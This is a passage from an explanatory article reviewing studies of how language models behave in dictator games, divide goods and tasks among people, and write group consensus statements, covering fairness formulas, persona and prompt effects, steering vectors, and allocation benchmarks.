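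Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Abbreviating the currency's name doesn't justify a different split, though the higher stakes of playing with 10 bitcoins instead of 10 dollars could. As the amount grew, Gemini gave away a larger share, whereas people tend to give a smaller one.

The results for individual models need some caution. Einwiller and colleagues list Llama among the models that the long prompts shifted, but also write that Llama did not significantly change its splits across system prompts. They are similarly inconsistent about DeepSeek, which they also describe as staying close to 50/50 in every setting. Each model also scored its own answers, first replying freely and then turning the reply into two numbers, the amount kept and the amount given. If it mixed them up, a selfish answer would count as generous. Poor scoring could therefore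 explain some of the erratic behaviour, and a single independent scorer could have ruled this out.

The answer format can matter as much as the wording. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave exactly $50 out of $100 in all 100 runs when it could name any amount. They then tested four models in five roles from economic games, including the dictator. Replacing the open question with a list of 21 options significantly changed the average choice in 55% of the combinations of model and role.

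### When an equal split beats keeping everything

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the first player's satisfaction is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α (often called envy) measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and β (often called guilt) measures how much the player minds having more. Only one term can apply at a time, because only one player can be ahead.

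Suppose a dictator gives away a share *p* of the pot, up to half. The dictator keeps 1 − p and is ahead by 1 − 2p, so

U = (1 − p) − β(1 − 2p) = 1 − β + (2β − 1)p

Giving more raises U only if 2β − 1 is positive, which means β must be greater than one half. Giving a dollar costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so the dislike of being ahead must be worth at least 50 cents per dollar of gap. With a pot of $100:

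| Amount given | U if β = 0.4 | U if β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | 40 |
| $30 | 54 | 46 |
| $50 | 50 | 50 |

The first player does best by keeping everything and the second by giving half, so neither would choose $30. Unless β is exactly one half, the formula predicts only these two choices, so it needs added randomness to explain the roughly 47% of people who give another amount.

A dislike of inequality can't explain giving away more than half, because beyond that point each extra dollar leaves the dictator poorer and widens the gap between the players. It therefore doesn't explain the behavior of the models that gave most of the money away in the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues.

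### Estimating the weights for language models

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper dated December 2025, estimated both weights for open models. In its version of the game, the other player could reject the offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot, so a selfish dictator would still offer nothing.

The researchers published the weights as logarithms and swapped the letters that usually stand for them. Converted back, the weight on being ahead was 3.7 for OLMo 2, 1.5 for Phi 4 and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, the only one of the nine models with an estimate below one half. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, which made an estimate impossible but implies a low weight. The researchers cite a meta-analysis that puts the two weights for people at about 0.42 and 0.49, and conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than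 humans.

But the eight higher estimates are all above 1, which implies that the model would rather destroy the money than keep all of it. With OLMo 2's weight of 3.7, keeping $100 while the other player gets nothing is worth 100 − 370, or −270, and both players getting nothing is worth 0. The experiment never offered the option of destroying the money, and the high estimates may only reflect how closely the model's answers cluster around half.

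The estimates also don't show how much a model's role mattered. The researchers described the game in three ways: the model advised Player A, took on the role of Player A, or read a first-person version in which it divided the money itself.

| Estimated share offered | Advising Player A | Playing Player A | First person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
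| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, offering about half requires a weight above one half and offering almost nothing requires a weight below one half, so no single weight fits Llama 4 Scout as both adviser and player. The difference may be defensible, because an adviser works for Player A, who keeps the most money by offering nothing. Even so, Scout would advise a person to do the opposite of what it would do itself.

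### Remembering the research

Some models' explanations suggest that they confused this game with the better-known ultimatum game, where a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing and a generous offer can therefore be good strategy. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% by citing research showing that people commonly accept offers of around 40% to 50%. In this game, however, Phi 4 would have earned more if its offer had been rejected. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake when it justified a minimal offer by saying that the other player would probably accept something rather than nothing.

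To check that the models responded to incentives, Cook and colleagues used a "pie game", in which one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take. Even a selfish player should divide the pot equally in this game, and the models did. But a model that answers "half" to every question about sharing would also pass this check. Gemma 3 most clearly distinguished the two games, offering about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game.

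The researchers also disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. The payoffs are the same as before, so a selfish trader offers no discount. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in this version, and other models' offers moved toward zero. The models' reasoning suggested that the disguise worked partly because it led them away from the published research on such games.

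This is weaker evidence against a fairness preference than it seems. Few people would expect a trader to give half of a position to an institutional buyer, so a model that understands social norms well should behave differently in the two versions. But the change shows that the weight the model puts on inequality can vary even when the payoffs are the same.

Results for the same model family can also conflict. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) used the ultimatum game to estimate the weights for a Gemma model and got 0.45 for being behind and 0.54 for being ahead. A model with a weight of 0.54 for being ahead should split the money equally in a dictator game, but Gemma 3 gave nothing. The versions and prompts may differ, but an operator couldn't rely on either result to predict how Gemma would behave in a new task.

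### Personas that describe a person and personas that state a preference

Ma tested whether models would become more or less generous for the same reasons as people. GPT-4o and nine open models each played 10,000 games using randomly generated personas with traits such as age, sex, income, education and a Myers–Briggs personality type. The other player was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the persona would meet later. In some games, the model could also take money.

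Most models' choices clustered around giving nothing or giving half, and varied less than people's. Ma then tested whether each of 14 factors changed the models' giving in the same direction as in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched on 10 factors and GPT-4o on 2. The maximum was 12, because human studies disagree about the effect of income and have no equivalent of a model's temperature setting. GPT-4o matched people in giving more to a stranger it would meet later and giving less when it could take money.

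The smallest models had more basic problems. Qwen 2.5 7B reported amounts that added up correctly in only 5% of its games, compared with 96% for GPT-4o, so Qwen's results are weak evidence of how generous it is.

A low score on Ma's test is a failure if the model is meant to simulate people, but it could be an advantage in an allocator, since a city is unlikely to want its model to give less because a persona is male. Ma also suggests that efforts to remove stereotypes from GPT-4o may have weakened these effects.

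Cook and colleagues found even weaker effects with 60 detailed personas. The assigned persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other models. A persona could change a model's explanation without changing the split. For example, as an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% and described this as a balance that fitted its professional values.

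Models respond much more predictably to a persona that states what it wants than to one that gives only an occupation or age, which leaves the model to guess what the person would consider fair. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) had models choose between two fixed divisions of money, one of which might give 400 to the other player and 600 to the model. With only a few exceptions, models told to value efficiency chose the highest total, those told to dislike inequality chose the smallest gap, and those told to be selfish chose the most for themselves.

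### Changing generosity inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the prompt. Cook and colleagues gave models pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in the models' internal activity. Adding this difference, called a control vector, to a model's activity as it runs pushes the model toward one description, and subtracting it pushes the model toward the other. They built the vector from the currency version of the game, but it also moved offers in the ordinary version toward zero or half. At extreme settings, even Gemma 3 moved toward equal splits.

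Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at what such a push changes. The study first appeared in April 2026 and used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of its money on average. Calling it a "generous decision maker" raised this only to 49.1%, while "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%. The experiment had four steps:

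1. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for the generous and selfish prompts, which were otherwise identical.
2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many simpler features, to find 2,048 features that distinguished the two prompts. The features also had to point in the same direction in eight reworded pairs.
3. They replaced the values of these features under one prompt with their values under the other, leaving the text unchanged.
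4. They combined the differences into one vector and added it to the model's activity under a prompt that mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness.

The third step tests whether the features affect the choice or only accompany it. One group of 328 features was more active when the model solved problems that required several steps of reasoning. Setting these features to their "selfish" values under the "generous" prompt reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. The reduction was 1.0 point for a group associated with quicker judgements and 0.6 points for a random group of the same size. The first group therefore affects the choice, but it accounts for only part of the 27-point gap between the prompts.

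In the fourth step, the vector moved the neutral model toward giving half or giving nothing, depending on the vector's sign. It had similar effects in other games. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money in the hope of getting some back, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector and fell to 2.8% with its reverse. The vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model write larger or smaller numbers.

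Zhang and colleagues therefore found something more general than a memorised answer to the dictator game. But they built the vector from the words "generous" and "selfish", so it may have much the same effect as adding one of those words to the prompt. The model clearly has an internal representation of generosity that can influence its choices, but this does not establish whether that representation produces the 46.4% under a neutral prompt.

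Stronger interventions are also less reliable. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised a model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Reversing the vector made choices slightly more selfish at weaker settings, but the gifts grew again at stronger ones. The model also began giving reasons that didn't match its choices and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which suggests the intervention was disrupting the model as well as changing its generosity.

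### A fairness preference or a safe answer

A model that splits the money equally may have a stable preference for fairness, or it may have learned in training to give a safe answer whenever a question looks like a test of fairness. Both would produce long runs of 50/50 splits, so the best way to tell which explanation is right is to change the task.

Some of the evidence suggests that models have a stable preference for fairness. The size of the pot hardly affected offers in the experiments by Cook and colleagues, and most of the models tested by Einwiller and colleagues offered close to half across ten wordings of the prompt. Other results are hard to reconcile with a stable preference. Offers changed depending on whether the prompt abbreviated "Bitcoin", and Llama 4 Scout's offers fell from 45% to 1% when it advised the player instead of playing the role itself.

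Newer models show a similar split between tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in October 2026. They gave the models 15 kinds of one-off choices, many about dividing money, and three games lasting up to five rounds. In one game, each token a player contributed returned more than a token to the two players combined but less than a token to the contributor. The researchers then estimated how much weight each model gave to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment.

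All three models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the one-off choices, but gave them almost no weight in the games. Planning ahead can't fully explain this, because even in the final round, when no later decisions remained, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted. The estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others, so the behaviour wasn't random. The models seem to have treated the one-off choices as questions about sharing and the games as contests to win.

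Inequality itself had almost no weight in either setting, which matters for the Fehr–Schmidt explanation. Every split of a fixed $100 has the same total, so a model that values both players' earnings equally and doesn't mind inequality has no reason to prefer one split over another. If such a model still chose $50, it would have to be for some other reason, such as a habit of answering "half".

The evidence therefore fits a learned default better than a fixed preference. Models tend strongly to share equally when they recognise a sharing problem, which depends partly on the wording. The person delegating the decision may still want an equal split, since that is also the human norm. But the tendency may disappear when an operator presents the same decision as a trade or a game.

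A dictator game in which the experimenter multiplies every dollar given by four could separate the two explanations more directly. If the dictator starts with $100, giving $20 leaves both players with $80, while giving $50 leaves the dictator with $50 and the other player with $200. A model that tries to equalize outcomes should give $20, and one that has learned to say "half" should give $50. Zhang and colleagues included games with this multiplier, but used them to test whether their vector still worked.

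Users can avoid much of this uncertainty by stating the split they want. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about their own earnings or only about their partner's, the average estimated weights on the partner's earnings in the games were 0.05 and 0.93, close to the intended 0 and 1. Models followed finer distinctions less closely. Instructions meant to give money a third or half of the total weight produced almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. Asking a model to be "fairly generous" may therefore leave much of the decision to its default, and naming an amount would be safer.

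## Models dividing resources among other people

An allocator divides jobs, household goods or public money among other people and, unlike the player in a dictator game, usually gets no share. The recipients often differ in what they want or what they can do with what they receive, so giving everyone the same amount can leave them unequally well off or waste something that one of them could have used.

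### What counts as a good division

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) use an example with two people and three goods to show how standards of fairness conflict. We can call the people Ana and Ben, and the goods a desk, a lamp and a bike. Each person puts a value on each item.

| | Desk | Lamp | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |

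| Standard | What it asks for | A division that meets it | Value to Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | the largest sum | Ana: desk and bike. Ben: lamp. | 80, 40 |
| Equality | the smallest gap | Ana: bike. Ben: desk. Lamp unused. | 35, 35 |
| Envy-freeness | nobody would rather have another person's share | Ana: desk. Ben: lamp. Bike unused. | 45, 40 |
| Helping the worst-off | the most for whoever gets least | Ana: desk. Ben: lamp and bike. | 45, 65 |
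| Product of utilities | the largest result when everyone's values are multiplied | Ana: desk and bike. Ben: lamp. | 80, 40 |

Researchers often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient. It adds up the differences in amount between each pair of people, then divides the sum by the average amount times the square of the number of people. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. If two people have 80 and 40, it is 0.17.

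In the division with the highest total, Ben values his lamp at 40 and Ana's desk and bike at 60, so he envies her. Every way of handing out all three items leaves someone envious. Researchers therefore often use a weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one good, which allows envy that would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Without the desk, Ana's share is worth 25 to Ben, so this division meets the weaker standard. There is always a way to hand out every item that meets this standard.

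The product rule agrees with total welfare here, but it often doesn't. Suppose one option gives two people 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The 9 and 1 split has the higher sum, 10 against 8, but the equal split has the higher product, 16 against 9. Under the product rule, equal proportional gains count equally, so raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 9 to 18. A less equal option can still rank higher if the gain is large enough. For example, 9 and 3 ranks above 4 and 4 under the product rule, but below it under a rule based only on the worst-off person.

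### Assigning work to recipients of different ability

The largest test of models as allocators is a simulated workplace. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) told each of 20 models that it was the mayor of a small town with a big project to finish. In each of 63 cases, the mayor had 50 tasks to assign to 12 team members. The tasks were maths problems and questions that required combining several facts, and the team members were smaller language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same members did well throughout a case.

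Members earned a commission for each assignment, whether or not they solved the task. The mayor saw every member's benchmark scores at the start and, after each assignment, their track records and the current efficiency and inequality figures. If a member failed, the mayor could give the task to someone else.

The benchmark has three measures:

- **Efficiency:** the number of solved tasks divided by their cost. An answer costs more if it is long or if the member that wrote it runs slowly.
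- **Fairness:** one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of assignments.
- **Overall score:** fairness multiplied by efficiency.

If *k* of the 12 members share all the work equally and the others get none, the fairness score is *k*/12. A score of 0.5 is therefore as unequal as splitting the work equally among six members and giving the other six none.

| Allocator | Overall score | Fairness | Efficiency |
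|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (ranked 1st) | 30.1 | 0.59 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (5th) | 28.0 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (6th) | 27.6 | 0.48 | 61.7 |
| Grok 4 (16th) | 22.2 | 0.62 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (19th) | 18.7 | 0.44 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (20th) | 18.0 | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Random assignment | 27.6 | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Fewest tasks first | 36.5 | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Highest returns first | 31.2 | 0.25 | 122.2 |

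All 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 on fairness, well below the score for random assignment. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian default, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in July 2026.

The models favoured some members heavily, but "utilitarian" is a questionable name for this. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of the people affected. In this story the members earn a commission for each assignment, even if the work fails, so efficiency benefits the project rather than the members, and the trade-off is between output and equality.

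The models weren't very good at producing output either. A rule that picked among the members with the highest returns so far was almost twice as efficient as the best model. This rule and the one that gave each task to the member with the fewest tasks both beat every model on the overall score, and random assignment beat 15 of the 20. Using each rule for half of the tasks would give a fairness score of about 0.6 and an efficiency of about 59, assuming equally many tasks were solved in each half. Both figures would be slightly better than those of DeepSeek-V3, the top model.

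### Why stronger models did worse

General ability was a poor guide to how well models ranked as allocators. Shi and colleagues compared their ranking with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two chatbot answers. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena but came 13th and 19th as allocators, while DeepSeek-V3 was 25th on Arena and first as an allocator. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about −0.6, so models that people preferred as chatbots tended to do worse as allocators.

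Some models probably divided tasks less equally because they relied more on the benchmark scores they saw at the start than on the members' actual results. The number of tasks GPT-5 gave each member had a correlation of 0.80 with those scores, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok 4 it was 0.88, while the correlation with actual returns was only 0.26. A large member can do well on benchmarks and still return little, because its slow answers are expensive. Stronger models giving less weight to equality would not explain why GPT-5 was both less fair and less efficient than GPT-4.1, since no way of weighing the two goals would favour that result.

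So the low scores partly reflect how the models weigh output against equality by default, and partly reflect misjudgement. The prompt told the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" without saying how much each goal should count or telling them to maximise the product of the two. Giving output more weight than the scoring formula does is consistent with that prompt, but choosing an allocation with less output and less equality than was possible is a mistake under either weighting.

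*EconEvals* (2025) tests a model's ability separately from how it balances competing goals. The model assigns tasks to workers of different productivity and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay, again without being told how much weight to give each. In separate runs, it has only one of these goals. If it can maximise revenue when that is its only goal but accepts less when it has both, the lower revenue is less likely to be due to inability.

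### How far persuasion moved the allocations

Shi and colleagues then added one of four messages arguing for more equality to the system prompts of the five best and five worst models. The table shows the average changes.

| Message | Change in fairness | Change in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of a reward for equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Threat of a penalty for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
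| Evidence that others consider equality right | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Appeal to fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.0 |

The threat affected some models much more than others. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness score by more than 0.2, to 0.70, and reduced its efficiency by about a quarter, while Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

The researchers see these shifts as a vulnerability, but whether they are one depends on who writes the message. An operator who threatens a penalty for inequality also tells the model that equality matters more than it might have assumed from the original prompt. Changing the allocation is then a sensible response, and a model that ignored the message would be harder to direct. It would be more worrying if a recipient could get more tasks by threatening the model, but all of the messages came through the system prompt. The experiment also had no message in favour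 of output and no plain instruction to give equality more weight, so it can't show whether the threats worked because of the penalty or because they clarified what the operator wanted.

Limiting how much the models could write had a less clear effect. Shi and colleagues report that models became more utilitarian when they had to explain each choice in one sentence. Inequality rose in eight of the nine models they list, but efficiency rose in only five. The other four became less efficient, and most of them also became less equal, which looks more like careless work than a change of priorities.

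### Told only to be fair

The workplace prompt mentioned efficiency, so the models could be expected to pay some attention to output. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) left efficiency out of their prompts in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. They listed how much each person valued each object and told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate the objects "fairly", without defining the word. They generated 200 cases for each setting they tested, typically with five people and 15 objects.

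Researchers compared the models with an algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares. Spliddit, a website that people used to divide real possessions, used this algorithm because it guarantees envy-freeness up to one good and chooses a division that can't be changed to help someone without hurting someone else.

| | Share of the highest possible total | Envy-freeness | Envy-freeness up to one good |
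|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 15% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 8% | 17% |
| Product algorithm | 86% | 67% | 100% |

The last two columns show how close divisions came to the standard on average. If someone's own share is worth 20 to them, and another person's share would still be worth 40 to them after losing one item, the division scores 50% on envy-freeness up to one good. Only the worst pair of people counts, so a single person who gets nothing can reduce the score to zero.

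The algorithm gave up six to eight percentage points of total welfare to remove all but the mildest envy, but the models did not make this trade. In another test, the researchers raised some people's values for every object, so maximizing total welfare meant giving those people most of the objects. As the gap between their values and everyone else's widened, the algorithm produced lower totals, while the models' totals stayed high and their fairness scores fell quickly.

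The models behaved much the same whether the story was about dividing heirlooms among siblings or machines among teams. They did better on fairness in 4,835 real cases from Spliddit, most of which involved two or three people.

A high total doesn't prove that a model was optimising for it. Cookson and colleagues also listed the values by object instead of by person, so that each line showed everyone's value for one object. Claude's and Gemini's totals went up and their fairness went down, although the information was the same. With this layout, the easiest method is to give each object to the person with the highest number on its line, which also maximises total welfare. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, which probably made them rely more on such shortcuts.

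An earlier version of the study, *Don't Try This at Home*, compared the same models with two simpler algorithms. In one, people take turns picking their favourite remaining object. In the other, each object goes to whoever values it most. The values in this version were random numbers from 0 to 10, which creates less conflict between fairness and total welfare. Claude struck a reasonable balance, with higher total welfare than turn-taking and less envy than the second algorithm. GPT-4o and Gemini did worse than turn-taking on every measure, including total welfare.

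### What people choose

Hosseini and Khanna compared models with people, which the previous two studies did not. They used ten small problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to human participants in 2007. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest division in each problem, 100 times per model. One problem is to divide three goods and 5 units of money among three people.

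| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with the matching number, the values are 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, but the third person would still rather have good 1, which they value at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead removes all envy and leaves values of 45, 40 and 50. About 55% of people chose the equal division and 13% the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8% of its answers, Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. Gemini chose the envy-free division in 4% of its answers, and the other three models never did.

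In another problem, the perfectly equal division was the most common human choice, at 33%. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 answers, and the other models never did. In two problems, though, the models left a good unused to avoid envy, as people did, so they weren't simply maximising the total. Across all ten problems, Claude found envy-free divisions slightly more often than people, in 51% of answers compared with 44%.

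The gap narrowed for some models when they could choose from a menu of four or five divisions, based on popular human answers, instead of working one out themselves. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never picked it, and Gemini most often chose the one with the highest total. GPT-4o and Claude seem to consider equality fair but usually fail to find an equal division on their own, while the other two seem to apply a different default. This fits the models' explanations, which often described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, a method that rarely ends in equal shares.

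In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people's judgements of compromise more closely match the sum or the product of each group's benefits. They asked US adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, one proposal saves two groups $101 per medical visit and the third $1, while another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

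When the two rules led to different options, 54% of people chose the one with the highest product and 17% the one with the highest sum. When charts illustrated the options, the share choosing the highest product rose to between 67% and 76%, even with a chart designed to illustrate the sum. People also preferred the highest product when a different option would have done more for the worst-off, so they weren't just protecting whoever had least. However, the word "compromise" may have encouraged them to look for a middle option, and people asked for the best use of public money might choose differently. Rosenfeld and Talmon's students also favoured the product in their choices, though not in their stated principles.

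A 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the proposal with the highest product even more often than people did. It differed from people in the cases that should have been easy, where one proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product. With the simplest numbers, GPT-4 picked that proposal no more often than chance in three of four versions of the prompt, while most people who had charts picked it. With more varied numbers, GPT-4 did better than chance in every version. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models were closer to guessing in both cases. A model can therefore agree with people about hard trade-offs without reliably applying the rule its answers seem to follow.

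### When the instruction named the standard

None of these prompts set a standard for dividing the resources, so no division broke a rule. Two of the studies also used prompts that did set one, and the models often failed to meet it.

Cookson and colleagues gave the models a mathematical definition of envy-freeness up to one good and told them to satisfy it. All three came closer to satisfying it than when asked only for fairness, but their scores still fell as the standard conflicted more with total welfare. The researchers then presented the same task as an abstract puzzle that didn't mention fairness or people sharing goods. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stayed steady as the conflict grew, but Claude's didn't.

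The puzzle required the same property, so the arithmetic was no easier. Cookson and colleagues suggest that the word "fairness" leads models to mix the stated criterion with their own idea of what is fair. But the puzzle also removed every other sign that this was an allocation task, so the word may not be the only cause. Either explanation gives operators a reason to define the goal mathematically and leave out moral vocabulary.

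Hosseini and Khanna gave models personas that cared about a particular standard of fairness. GPT-4o minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers when told that it cared about doing so, and the other models almost never did. GPT-4o and Claude did better when the standard was envy-freeness or helping the worst-off, but met each in fewer than half of their answers. GPT-4o could usually recognise an equal division on a menu, so its failure to produce one when told to is mostly an execution error. Some explanations also contained plain mistakes, such as comparing two values wrongly or misusing a definition.

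These models date from 2024. The 2026 models in Du's tests made no errors with simple stated rules, so current models would probably do better on problems this small. But the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of goods, and fifteen objects can be divided among five people in about 30 billion ways.

As with counting votes, code can do the dividing once the operator has chosen a standard. Cookson and colleagues propose using the model for what algorithms can't do, such as detecting from the descriptions that two items are substitutes, or that someone has probably mistyped a value. The algorithm then uses the corrected numbers.

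### Why models halve cash and chase totals elsewhere

Most models in dictator games gave the other player about half. But similar models, and sometimes the same ones, left some people with almost nothing when dividing objects or jobs.

One possible reason is the stated goal. The workplace prompt set efficiency as a goal and reported it after every assignment, which must have had some influence. But the stated goal can't be the main reason, because Cookson and colleagues asked only for fairness and still got high totals and a lot of envy.

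Asking a model to split a fixed $100 can't show whether it prefers higher totals, because every division adds up to the same amount. Testing for that preference requires divisions with different totals. The same values could therefore explain GPT-4o's different results in two experiments. It split the money equally in Wang and colleagues' dictator game, but *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* found it fairly efficiency-minded when it chose between two divisions with different totals.

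The word "fair" explains less of how models divide resources. They split cash in half without it, and in the object-sharing experiments it didn't lead to equal divisions. But it does affect how models judge a division. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented each model with a share of a pirates' treasure as if it were the model's own and asked whether the share was acceptable. Models approved fewer shares when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable", although the strongest reasoning models changed less.

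The last explanation is that equal divisions can be hard to find. Halving $100 is easy, but dividing 15 objects equally means searching through a huge number of combinations. The results on menus support this explanation for GPT-4o and Claude. Cookson and colleagues' results also support it, because when there were exactly as many objects as people, the models often gave everyone one object, even if that lowered the total. Similarly, Hosseini and Khanna found that when all recipients valued the goods identically, every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, even though whoever had received the less valuable goods needed more money to catch up. The models seem to equalise whatever is easy to count, whether or not this makes people equally well off.

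Differing values and difficulty together account for most of the contrast, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes. A simple test would have a model divide ten hours of machine time between someone who makes three parts an hour and someone who makes one. The arithmetic is as easy as halving cash, but the number of parts made depends on the split. If the model gave each person five hours, difficulty would have held it back in the other tasks. If it gave all ten to the faster worker, it would be pursuing output.

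### Defaults that depend on the question

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's answer about what is fair depends on how the question is asked, so a council may not be able to rely on asking once.

Han and colleagues gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered about shares of a treasure divided among four pirates. People called their share acceptable 73% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Terra only 30%. When asked whether to keep their share or swap it for another pirate's, people kept theirs 31% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 26%. The strongest models almost always accepted envy-free shares and very rarely accepted others. Models may have done worse at avoiding envy as allocators because the allocators were older models, and because it is much easier to notice that someone else has a better share than to find a division in which nobody envies anyone else.

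Three of the models wrote out their reasoning, which depended strongly on the question. When asked about a swap, they mostly considered their own gain. When asked whether a share was acceptable, they mostly checked for envy if they were shown what the other pirates thought of the shares. If they saw only their own share, they usually checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total.

Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, tried to place each model on a scale between total welfare and helping the worst-off. They assumed that it judges an outcome by

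M = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

where *s* is the harm to each group, *w* is the group's weight and a lower M is better. At p = 1, this is the average harm. As *p* grows, the worst-affected group counts for more, until at infinity only that group matters. Suppose two equally weighted groups suffer harms of 9 and 1 in one outcome, and 6 each in another. At p = 1 the first outcome is better, with 5 against 6. At p = 2 it is worse, with 6.4 against 6.

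The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout to choose between pairs of outcomes after a disaster, and used each answer to narrow down *p*. When the search started at *p* = 1, all four models' answers were close to utilitarian. When it started at infinity, they tended to be more egalitarian. Becquey and colleagues suspect the models adjusted their answers to match the position the first questions seemed to imply. The models may also have had no stable position, in which case the search could stay near its starting point. Either way, a council that used only one version of the questionnaire would have gotten a precise estimate of the models' preference that the other version contradicted.

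## The Habermas Machine and statements written for small groups

Researchers usually evaluate a group statement by asking the group's members whether they endorse it, because they can't check it against the values people assign to goods, as they can with a division of those goods. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built for groups of about five people, is designed to write statements that members will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

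### The first version

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the first version of the Habermas Machine from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They recruited 746 groups, totalling 3,211 people in the UK, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. Each member wrote a short opinion, and the system wrote statements meant to win the whole group's agreement.

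One copy of Chinchilla takes the question and the opinions and generates 16 candidate statements. It was trained on earlier statements that participants had rated as high in quality. A second, separately trained copy is a reward model, which outputs a score instead of text. The score predicts how strongly a person would agree with a given statement, based on the question and that person's opinion.

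The system then combines the predicted scores into one number for the group, using the power mean that Becquey and colleagues used, with equal weights and p = 1 − α. Here the scores measure approval instead of harm, so the system picks the candidate with the highest result. At α = 0 the result is the average score, and larger values of α give more weight to the least satisfied members. The main experiments used α = 0.

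Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of Chinchilla with an ordinary prompt in more than 70% of comparisons. They also rated the best generated statement above the best opinion from another member 65% of the time, although members had written their opinions to express their own views, not to find agreement. In 41% of cases where a question divided the group, at least one statement had every member's agreement, even if only mild.

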